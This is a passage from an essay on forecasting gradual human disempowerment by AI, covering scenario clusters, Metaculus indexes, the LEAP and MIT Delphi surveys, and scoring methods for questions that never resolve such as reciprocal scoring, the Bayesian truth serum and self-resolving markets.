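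In the same month, CSET, the Georgetown think tank whose index Nuño Sempere liked, published a simplified version of the method in *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020). The paper starts with two uncertainties about 2025: whether tensions between the United States and China would rise, and whether the American AI industry would boom. It drops the combination of falling tensions and a declining industry, which experts thought unlikely, and presents stories for the other three combinations.

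The team then looked for trends that would distinguish the scenarios. Rising tensions would be evidence against "Virtually Integrated", the future with a global, remote workforce, and for both "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and "Domestic & Securitized". More commercial spending on AI research would help separate those two. Trends such as tension can't be observed directly, so the team chose indicators with published data for each. For tension, they used trade, Chinese visas, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

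About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast the indicators. CSET compared their forecasts with a projection from past data, and measured the surprise like this:

Trend departure = (forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval

The confidence interval is the range in which the figure will probably fall, based on past data. Dividing the departure from the projection by the interval's width lets a small change in a steady series count for as much as a big change in an erratic one. For 2021, forecasters expected trade of $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142 ÷ 156, or 0.9. CSET counted this as positive because falling trade is a sign of rising tension.

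The four indicators of tension scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average about 0.6. Weighting trade at one half, flights at one tenth and the other two at one fifth each would give 0.8.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two tense futures were ahead. But the largest departure by far was 5.2, for remote software jobs, which pointed to Virtually Integrated. If CSET had averaged all the trends that bore on each future, counting those that pointed away from it as negative, Virtually Integrated would have come first with 0.86, ahead of Tense Economic-Security Balance with 0.33 and Domestic & Securitized with −0.86. The remote-jobs indicator would have outweighed all the others, in the middle of a pandemic that had sent programmers home. CSET sensibly chose not to calculate this second average because it thought that, with so few indicators, doing so would magnify errors.

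CSET later tried adding crowd forecasts to a debate among experts and policymakers, and noted that policymakers did not yet use such forecasts regularly.

### A cluster for gradual disempowerment

The same steps work for a slow loss of human influence, at least in theory. The two uncertainties that seem to matter most are whether institutions still need human work and whether people still have a real say in what those institutions do.

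| | People keep a real say | People lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions need human work | Busy citizens | Rubber stamps |
| Institutions don't need it | Shareholders | Spectators |

"Spectators" is the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In one version, companies replace most of their staff in the early 2030s, and governments replace the lost income tax with a tax on AI profits. Ministries save money by letting software decide who gets benefits. Officials are supposed to check the decisions, but there are thousands of them, and officials soon approve nearly all. Voters complain and ministers sympathise, but nobody in the ministry understands the old system well enough to restore it. "Shareholders" is closer to what Tom Davidson expects, although he doubts that power would be spread widely. In that scenario the jobs also disappear, but people live on dividends or redistributed taxes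 and can still overrule the machines.

The two stories start in the same way, so falling wages can't show which of them is coming true. The useful indicators concern what happens after the jobs have gone. A cluster for 2035 might contain these five questions:

| Question | Spectators | Shareholders | Is there a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will payroll taxes and social security contributions have fallen by a fifth as a share of OECD tax revenue since 2025? | Likely | Likely | Yes, official statistics |
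| In most countries the OECD surveys, will under 20 per cent of adults say the political system gives people like them a say? | Likely | Unlikely | Yes, if the survey continues |
| Will any G7 parliament have repealed a law that let AI make binding decisions about citizens? | Unlikely | Likely | Yes, published laws |
| In at least three G7 countries, will under 5 per cent of appeals against AI decisions on benefits succeed? | Likely | Unlikely | Only if governments record which decisions AI made |
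| In at least three national agencies, will officials reject under 1 per cent of AI recommendations? | Likely | Unlikely | Only if agencies count rejections |

The last step is to read the answers back into the scenarios. Suppose someone thinks Spectators and Shareholders are equally likely and ignores the other two futures. They give the question on appeals a 60 per cent chance of a yes in Spectators and 20 per cent in Shareholders. If the answer turns out to be yes, the chance of Spectators rises to:

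(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

The tax question might be 90 per cent likely to resolve yes in both futures. The same calculation would then leave the estimate at 50 per cent, however far revenue fell.

They can also update before 2035. With those assumptions, the overall chance of a yes on appeals is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 per cent. If forecasters later raise it to 50 per cent, the implied chance of Spectators rises from 50 to 75 per cent, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50 per cent. A ten-point change in the forecast moves the estimate by 25 points, so small errors in the forecast matter a lot. Forecasters might also have changed their minds for an unrelated reason, such as a new rule that makes appeals harder to win in any future.

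The questions overlap, so the effects calculated for each one can't simply be multiplied together. For example, officials who reject hardly any software recommendations will probably also have few recorded losses on appeal if the same software advises the people who hear the appeals. Multiplying the effects of these two answers would count the same evidence twice.

### Scenario tournaments on Metaculus

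Metaculus and others have tried most of these steps for AI. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how suddenly AI advances, how many groups lead and whether laboratories and countries cooperate. About 20 experts and forecasters then ranked the developments that could lead to each scenario and wrote questions about the top twenty or so. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

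The workshop aimed to reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, so there was little reason to include indicators of human influence. One result was a 51 per cent chance that more than ten groups would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 under some hardware policies, and a 68 per cent chance under others. This helps in judging how hard a race would be to control, but reveals little about people's influence over their own governments.

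The workshop also illustrates the problem with detailed scenarios. In one group's story, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was nearly right. Terrorists then use a similar model for mass blackmail in 2026, and the outrage leads to an international pause. At that point in the story, China still hasn't trained a model as good as GPT-4, but Chinese laboratories had actually passed that level by 2025. The group could have described a pause without specifying China's progress, but the story would have been vaguer and probably less interesting to discuss.

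A later project, also called AI Pathways, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, describes two more hopeful scenarios. In one, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful tools that don't act by themselves. In the other, decentralised groups develop technology with an emphasis on defence. Metaculus posted questions on the milestones in each, with a $5,000 prize for the eight people who wrote the best comments. These scenarios are more relevant to who is in charge, but they describe how humans could keep control rather than how they could lose it.

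*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, is the best known of the scenarios. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, which leads to extremely rapid gains in capabilities and an arms race between the United States and China. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus series on the scenario's milestones. In July 2026, the series listed 16 questions, covering capabilities, the arms race and government oversight. As with the conditional trees, the starting point shapes the questions, so anyone who wants questions about the slow loss of influence has to write a scenario about it first.

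Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) did something close to that. The series is about futures in which artificial general intelligence arrives without causing human extinction, and its introduction asks how power will be distributed. It began with 33 questions, including several on slow outcomes. In October 2026 Metaculus showed these forecasts for five years after AGI:

| Question | Median forecast | Forecasters |
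|---|---|---|
| Share of the US population in employment | 39.7% | 28 |
| US inequality (Gini index, where 100 means one person has everything) | 48.7 | 29 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.5% | 35 |
| An AI company has had to honour a promise to share windfall profits | 1% | 41 |
| Humans are extinct | 1% | 168 |

About 60 per cent of American adults have jobs now, so a fall to below 40 per cent would mean that about a third of employment had disappeared. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected a much smaller drop even if AI improves rapidly, though they were forecasting labour-force participation, which also includes people looking for work.

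Together, the answers suggest a future with far fewer jobs and no automatic sharing of profits, but in which most people survive and few are destitute. This combination may not be what any one forecaster expects, because different people answered each question. Someone who expects mass unemployment, for example, may also expect much more poverty than the median forecast. A tournament would have to collect complete sets of answers from the same people to find out which outcomes they expect to occur together.

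### Three indexes

Metaculus also combines the answers to a cluster of questions into a single number from −100 to 100, called an index. The index's author chooses the questions, decides whether a yes on each raises or lowers the total, and gives each one a weight. The author can base the weights on value of information, as in the *Conditional Trees* study, but Metaculus also allows weights that are completely "vibes-based".

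The weights given to the questions in an index can reverse its conclusion. Suppose an index of society's readiness has two questions, one with a 70 per cent chance of a yes and the other with 20 per cent. On a scale from −100 for a certain no to 100 for a certain yes, these are worth 40 and −60. With equal weights the index is −10, which suggests that society won't be ready. If the first question has three times the weight of the second, the index is (3 × 40 − 60) ÷ 4 = 15, which suggests that it will be.

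The weights for Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* came from a workshop in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030, and each proposed three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed the list to eight questions, and each participant divided ten points among those. Two questions tied for the most points. One was whether a law would make AI developers follow their own safety policies and accept outside audits, and the other was whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents. Both concern AI safety rules. A proposed question about a global treaty to share the benefits of AI was closer to gradual disempowerment, but such a treaty could make people richer without giving them more influence.

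The AI Diffusion Index has 21 questions on how quickly society will adopt AI up to 2030, according to Metaculus. One of them, Metaculus' *Business leaders describing their AI deployment mature in 2029* (2025), had a median forecast of 75.4 per cent from only three forecasters. It concerns slow change and can be answered by a survey, but it does not measure whether the staff of a company with "mature" AI still make any decisions.

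The US Democracy Threat Index comes closest to a measure of human influence, though it is not about AI. Metaculus (2025) built it with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, who chose 39 indicators in six areas, from elections to the reliability of information. The index is the unweighted average probability of the 39 events, and a higher value means a greater threat.

Bright Line Watch started with principles that a country could abandon gradually. One is that losing politicians publicly concede defeat. The question for this principle is whether at least two losing major-party candidates for governor or senator will refuse to publicly concede after competitive races. Another principle is that the president's powers can't expand beyond constitutional limits. One question for it is whether Kalshi and Polymarket will both show a chance above 20 per cent that a party nominates a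 twice-elected former president.

Metaculus asks each question about a two-year period, then repeats it for the next. This is a good way to detect a slow change using datable events. If 8 of the 39 events happen in one period, 12 in the next and 17 in the one after, the decline is clear even if no single event was dramatic. Question writers could track disempowerment the same way, by asking every two years whether each of forty public bodies had stopped requiring a person to approve certain decisions.

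In Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, Scott Alexander liked that anyone can inspect the index's questions and that forecasts can reflect a rising danger before anything has happened. In late 2025 forecasters expected the index for 2027–28 to reach 47 per cent, or about 18 of the 39 events. The forecast later settled at 39 per cent, or about 15 events.

His main worry was the choice of questions. A question on bribery counts purchases of a cryptocurrency with links to the president, a method that so far only Republicans have used. Leaving it out would have favoured Republicans, but it would be hard to prove that the question writers had looked as hard for Democrats' methods. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was blunter, calling Bright Line Watch a group of left-wing academics. Metaculus replied that the group had also harshly criticised the Biden administration,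 but agreed to reconsider the label "nonpartisan".

Alexander also distrusts the index's figures for 2021 to 2024. The authors wrote the questions in 2025, with the latest threats in mind, and then checked how many had already happened, so the earlier years may look too healthy. He expects the bias to fade as long as the questions stay the same, because nobody can adjust them to suit later disputes. Fixed questions would help an index of disempowerment in the same way, but they could also become obsolete. For example, a list written in 2026 might track chatbots closely and miss whatever replaces them.

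### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Scenarios can also be the answer options in a forecasting question. In its first LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked the panel to forecast which description would fit best. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. Critics raised two objections, and the Institute accepted one.

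One objection to Karger and colleagues' survey was that even its slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do day-long freelance software jobs and write a short song as good as a record label's, and household robots can make coffee. The survey had no option for less progress than that, so calling it "slow" might have made the faster scenarios seem more reasonable. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, which covers anything slower too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI agents now often finish software tasks of that length, so the objection is much weaker for software. Still, the dispute shows how much a set of scenarios depends on the choice of end points.

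The other objection was that the 23 per cent was a forecast of a vote share, not the probability of the scenario. The Institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so that it could score the answers. That percentage differs from the scenario's probability in the same way that a party's expected share of the vote differs from its chance of winning.

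Two experts could both answer 60 per cent for rapid progress while expecting very different futures. One might think there is a 60 per cent chance of a breakthrough so obvious that every panellist will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise none will. The other might be sure that progress will be mixed and that the panel will split 60 to 40. Their answers don't show which future they expect. The Institute changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

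A vote in 2035 on whether "Spectators" or "Shareholders" had come true would have the same problem, but worse. People might agree on every published figure and still disagree about which scenario had happened, so anyone forecasting the vote would partly be forecasting that disagreement.

### More AI or less human influence?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact predictions. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could likewise plan for several AI futures and decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. Most of the available indicators measure what AI can do or how much people use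 it.

The triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest are mostly about capability, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. This focus is deliberate, as they distinguish a capability's existence from its widespread use and its effects on society, and point out that most forecasting methods deal with the first. For labour policy, they think governments can respond to effects such as job losses as these appear, because economic change gives governments more time. That assumes people will still have enough leverage to make governments respond.

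Their review also notes that making a question about AGI resolvable means choosing a narrower target, which is easier to reach, so platforms' dates for AGI are probably too early. A narrow question about disempowerment could have the opposite effect, because a question about cancelled elections might resolve "no" long after elections have stopped mattering.

Measures of use have a different weakness, because they don't separate AI that gives people more power from AI that takes it away. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expects AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the survey, and to provide daily companionship for 15 per cent of adults. The heavy users could include a programmer who lets AI write all her code and might now start a company that would once have needed fifty people,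 as well as a benefits officer who is there only to sign the decisions AI writes for him.

The same ambiguity affects *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects indicators specifically on gradual disempowerment. It covers AI's growing influence over the economy, culture and society, but that growth comes at people's expense only if AI is making choices that people used to make, or would want to make, for themselves.

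Even the most informative questions in the Spectators cluster are ambiguous in this way. Officials might reject under 1 per cent of recommendations because they have stopped reading them, or because the recommendations are excellent. Interviews with staff could help show which. An auditor could also slip deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the officials catch. If the officials reject 1 per cent of ordinary recommendations and 95 per cent of the planted errors, they are still paying attention.

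### Counting who can decide

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure influence itself, using concepts from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome when they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

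In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace members one at a time.

| Committee | All-human coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number and size of the coalitions never change, so someone who tracked only those would see nothing wrong. But their make-up does change. The first AI member reduces the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four, and once a third joins, people can no longer decide anything by themselves, while the AI systems can.

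Moon and Boudreaux call this route "AI enfranchisement". People can also lose influence when fewer of them take part, as when a single official replaces the committee. In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could in principle consist entirely of people, as in Davidson's prediction of a small ruling elite, so an observer would still need to know who is in it.

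The third route is control of the agenda. Suppose five people choose a new head of the health service from three candidates, but an AI system picked those three from 400 applicants. All ten three-person coalitions that could decide the vote are entirely human, but they can choose only among the candidates the system selected. To detect this, somebody has to record who set the options as well as who voted.

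The report recommends minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military, and regular checks on whether organisations could still return decisions to people. These recommendations would be relatively easy to turn into forecasting questions, such as whether any G20 central bank will give an AI system a vote on interest rates by 2035. The answer would be public and hard to dispute, but it would probably be no even if every governor had followed the same system's advice for years.

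So streetlight bias also affects the choice of indicators. Question writers who stop counting deaths can end up counting formal votes, AI subscriptions or refusals to concede, because data on those is available too. In the Spectators cluster, the tax question has the best data, but its answer wouldn't help distinguish the two futures. The two questions that most directly concern who decides would need records that nobody keeps yet.

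But the gap is easier to fix at this level. No law could create a data source for "Have humans lost their influence?" A government could, however, order its agencies to publish how many AI recommendations their staff reject, how many planted errors they catch and how many appeals succeed. Forecasters could start work once the first year's figures came out. The planted errors would still cover only the kinds of mistake the auditor had thought of, and an official who spots every one may have no power to change the system.

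## Asking for judgements that will never be scored

Public agencies may take years to start recording how often their staff overrule AI systems. Until they do, researchers could ask people who know the agencies how much say the staff still have. Nobody could check the answers against an outcome, so this would be unscored elicitation. Unlike a conditional question or a scenario cluster, it doesn't need any question that resolves.

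### What the freedom costs

"Will humans have lost most of their influence by 2035 because AI has replaced them?" is unusable as a forecasting question, but a survey could ask it unchanged. Survey questions don't need a resolution source, a threshold or even a deadline. Researchers could also ask questions that have no outcome, such as whether a comfortable life without influence would be bad.

The drawback of an unscored survey is that experts face no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose an expert believes that a disaster has a 10 per cent chance but says 30 per cent, hoping to encourage stricter regulation. Under the Brier score, this exaggeration would raise the expert's expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.13. Most experts are presumably honest, but scoring also gives honest experts a reason to look things up, and over time it shows them where they went wrong.

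When answers won't be scored, question writers and respondents also have less reason to avoid vague terms. If a tournament leaves "influence" undefined, forecasters who lose points will complain. Survey respondents have no points to lose, so each can choose a meaning without mentioning the ambiguity.

### How the MIT Delphi study worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a large recent example of unscored elicitation. It uses the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War. Panellists answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent panellists, and seeing others' reasons helps them notice when they have misread a question.

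The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October they saw the whole panel's ratings and anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November with October's results. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

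The 24 risks came from an MIT database that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
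| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Failures of AI systems | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Gradual disempowerment isn't on the list, but several of its parts are. "Loss of human agency" is about people who hand key decisions to AI systems and may end up disempowered or mentally enfeebled. The list also includes unemployment, power centralisation and the devaluation of human effort. No item covers how these losses might reinforce one another.

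For each risk, experts split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale defined every level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
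| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

According to MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A "catastrophe" could therefore be a total surveillance state in which nobody dies.

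The experts gave judgements about two possible futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the second description this short, so one expert may have pictured a few safety tests and another a new regulator.

### What the panel said

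The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Mitigation reduces the risk of power centralisation less than it reduces the two risks above it. One panellist called power centralisation the most stubborn risk, because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. Inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10 per cent, at 11 per cent.

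Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks. With mitigations, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so the panel must have given it a chance of between 5 and 10 per cent. Its business-as-usual figure was presumably somewhat higher. One panellist gave it 10 per cent without mitigations and 5 with them, and named gradual disempowerment as something that cheap controls seldom address.

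This is about as close as any survey has come to a number for gradual disempowerment, but the written comments show that the experts agreed little on what they were rating. The panellist who gave 10 and 5 per cent also mentioned financial losses above $10,000 that had already occurred. Another was thinking of suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. A third feared that society would come to rely on millions of AI agents and be unable to switch them off. Because the panellists had such different outcomes in mind, the average of their answers is not the probability of any single outcome.

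The word "catastrophic" is also broader than it sounds. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the losses would reach $100 billion, even in a future that was going well. Another thought that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year. Over five years, losses at that rate would count as catastrophic, so by this estimate a catastrophe is already under way that most people haven't noticed.

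The five-level scale may also have raised the figures. People tend to spread probability fairly evenly over the categories they are offered, and an expert with no idea who did so would give "catastrophic" 20 per cent. That is close to the panel's answers for the two most dangerous risks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralisation, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, would not reflect a bias shared by all the experts, because it measures only how much the average might have varied with a different sample of them.

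Asking for judgements that would never be scored did not remove the streetlight bias either. The researchers concede that their thresholds may be easier to imagine for security risks than for gradual social change, which could have affected the ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when every expert chose three top concerns from the whole list without using the scale. Some of that difference may come from experts worrying about subjects they know less well, since they had rated severity only in their own fields. But the severity scale, which counts deaths and dollars, could also have hidden a slow harm that they thought important.

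The study's forecasts can be partly checked. If 18 risks each have at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, on average at least 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 of them should produce one by then. This holds even if the risks are linked, although links make it more likely that none or many will. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be some evidence against the panel's estimates. But somebody would first have to decide whether a "global breakdown of truth and trust" had occurred, and which of the 24 risks had caused it.

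A commenter on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post that announced the results, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they wouldn't, AI might simply have become associated with old dangers as it spread into everything.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecasts implied about a 15 per cent chance by 2031 of a smaller event, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance, 21.5 per cent, to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, by a slightly earlier date. Taken at face value, the Delphi panel thinks a million deaths are more likely than the LEAP forecasters think 50 deaths are.

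Much of this contradiction comes from the definitions. Both surveys set the damage threshold at $100 billion, so the Delphi threshold is higher only for deaths. The Delphi definition also includes harms that LEAP leaves out, such as the collapse of democracy. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas Delphi panellists could add up the damage from five years of scams.

LEAP also reports the experts' median answer, while the Delphi study reports the mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. If five experts answer 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 per cent, their median is 5 and their mean is 20. The Delphi experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people often specialise in a danger because it worries them. LEAP's panel includes many economists and computer scientists who don't work on AI risk.

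### Predicting the other forecasters

Researchers have looked for ways to reward careful answers without waiting for an outcome. One is reciprocal scoring, used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which scores forecasters on how closely they predict another skilled group's median forecast. Suppose that group's median probability of permanent disempowerment by 2100 is 8 per cent. Under a squared-error rule, a forecaster who predicted 7 per cent gets a penalty of (0.07 − 0.08)² = 0.0001. One who predicted 3 per cent gets (0.03 − 0.08)² = 0.0025, which is 25 times as large.

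The idea is that if the other forecasters are skilled and have the same evidence, the best guess at their answer is whatever the evidence supports, so each forecaster has a reason to study the evidence. In theory, though, the method guarantees only that forecasters will try to predict the group. Someone who believes 3 per cent but expects the others to say 8 per cent should answer 8, so researchers who also want personal beliefs have to ask for them separately.

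Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 on questions that did resolve. Forecasters scored on predicting their peers' forecasts were about as accurate as those scored on real outcomes. This is encouraging, but people who forecast short-run questions have usually had practice and feedback, and nobody has had either on the loss of human influence.

The XPT also shows how much a score depends on which group participants are asked to predict. After months of discussion, its experts still put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while its superforecasters put it at about 0.4 per cent. A participant could get one perfect score by answering 3 per cent when predicting the experts and another by answering 0.4 per cent when predicting the superforecasters, even though at least one of those answers must be badly wrong as a forecast of extinction.

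### Answers that are surprisingly common

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in the journal *Science* in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

Score for an answer = ln(share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

The average prediction is a geometric mean. Suppose a survey asks civil servants whether AI now makes the important decisions in their department. Everybody predicts that 25 per cent will say yes, but 40 per cent do. Those who said yes score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and those who said no score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. A second score, for the accuracy of the prediction, takes 0.05 off each person's total, but would have taken nothing off for a prediction of 40 per cent.

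This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A civil servant who has watched AI take over the decisions will expect more colleagues to say yes than one who hasn't. Each person should therefore expect their true opinion to be more common than people predict on average. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, nobody can expect to score higher by lying, provided the group is large and its members start from the same beliefs.

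In a 2012 test, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked about 2,000 psychologists whether they had used questionable research methods. They told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the Bayesian truth serum. Of the psychologists given this incentive, 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of those without it. The higher figure is probably nearer the truth, since few scientists would falsely confess to fraud. Being told about the incentive may have raised the figure more than the scoring formula itself did, because the psychologists had no easy way to work out their scores.

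The serum suits part of the problem well. Officials may be embarrassed to admit that they approve whatever the software recommends, and a method that draws out such admissions would supply evidence no agency publishes. But it only draws out what people believe, so officials who mistakenly believe they are still in charge will say so.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs to learn the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each gives a probability. After every forecast, the market may close at random. It then pays all but a few of the forecasters according to how close they were to the final prediction. If *p* is a forecaster's own probability and *q* is the final one, the payment depends on:

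Score = *q* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)

If the final prediction is 8 per cent, an earlier forecast of 8 per cent scores −0.279 and one of 3 per cent scores −0.309, where scores closer to zero are better.

The last forecaster's estimate stands in for the truth because that person can draw on more information than anyone before them. Suppose you believe the probability is 8 per cent. You think there is a one-in-four chance that later evidence will raise a sensible person's estimate to 20 per cent, and that otherwise it will lower the estimate to 4 per cent. The average later estimate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%, so reporting your own belief gives you the best expected score. In theory, this holds as long as you expect later forecasters to be honest and at least as well informed as you. If you expect them to panic after a frightening film, you can expect a better score by predicting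 their panicked estimates than by reporting your own belief.

The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls "market" a misnomer, because the participants trade in turn with a central market maker and not with one another. It is more critical of ordinary prediction markets that settle at their own final price. That price isn't tied to anything outside the market, so the market can become a bubble in which people buy only because they expect others to.

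The review also describes a 2019 study of a market on whether scientific findings would hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. The repeat experiments took so long that the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. Those prices turned out to have correctly predicted the results for about 75 per cent of the findings. As the review points out, this is not evidence for self-settling markets, because the traders thought real results would decide their bets.

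### When everybody makes the same mistake

Reciprocal scoring, the truth serum and self-resolving markets all compare people's answers with other people's answers, so an error that everyone shares can survive. Suppose every forecaster overlooks how governments might change once they no longer need income tax, and puts disempowerment at 1 per cent when the evidence supports 10. Under reciprocal scoring they all get a perfect score, and anyone who spots the mistake and says 10 per cent gets a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081. If forecasts were scored against the real outcome, that person could at least hope to score better than the others.

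The three methods treat a lone dissenter differently, however. In a self-resolving market, a dissenter who can explain the mistake may profit by persuading the people who come later. The truth serum can even favour a minority. In a 2017 paper, Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes. The people who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also knew that most others would get it wrong, so "no" was more common than people had predicted on average. Across several sets of questions, choosing the surprisingly common answer led to about a fifth fewer errors than choosing the most common one.

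But this works only if somebody in the group knows the answer. Nobody can look up whether humanity is on course to lose its influence the way they can look up a state capital. A surprisingly common opinion on that question might come from people with special insight, or it might be a fashionable mistake that spread faster than anyone had noticed.

### Written reasons and open questions

The reasons behind a number matter more when the number can't be checked. In the Delphi study, experts' comments helped the researchers find a faulty question. The item on AI welfare was about harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale had no category for that. From the numbers alone, the panel would have seemed unconcerned, but the comments showed that experts had struggled to adapt the scale, so the researchers left the item out of the main charts.

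One reader of the LEAP announcement doubted that experts were calibrated well enough for their dates to be informative, and wanted more effort to go into finding cruxes, the points a disagreement depends on. A member of the LEAP team replied that forecasting and finding cruxes went together, since the answer to a question about a crux would change people's forecasts. The reader agreed that giving numbers forces experts to be concrete, but thought experts weren't used to identifying their own cruxes. The reader suggested ending each survey with an optional question asking whether anything else would help in understanding the topic.

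The suggestion takes almost no effort to adopt and suits gradual disempowerment well. LEAP panellists already give reasons with each forecast, but those reasons are about the question they were asked. A panellist worried about the tax base has no obvious place to say so in a survey on test scores and chips.

LEAP has also used open questions to find new forecasting questions. For example, it asked panellists to list the cognitive limitations of AI and turned the most common replies into a question for the next wave. Panellists could similarly be asked how they would notice that people were losing their influence. But choosing the most common replies would favour what experts already talk about, and making them resolvable would bring back the streetlight bias. Somebody should also read the unusual replies that only one person gave.

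The first three waves of LEAP produced 1.7 million words of reasons, which would take a fast reader about three working weeks to read. Language models can now summarise them in minutes, and the Delphi panellists saw summaries of this kind between rounds, with the original comments underneath. The originals are worth keeping because a summary that leaves out a strange remark may lose the only new idea in the set. Reasons can also mislead, since a fluent argument for an estimate of 40 per cent may persuade a panel more than a clumsy one for 4 per cent, and no later result will show which argument was better.

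### An unchecked number or no number

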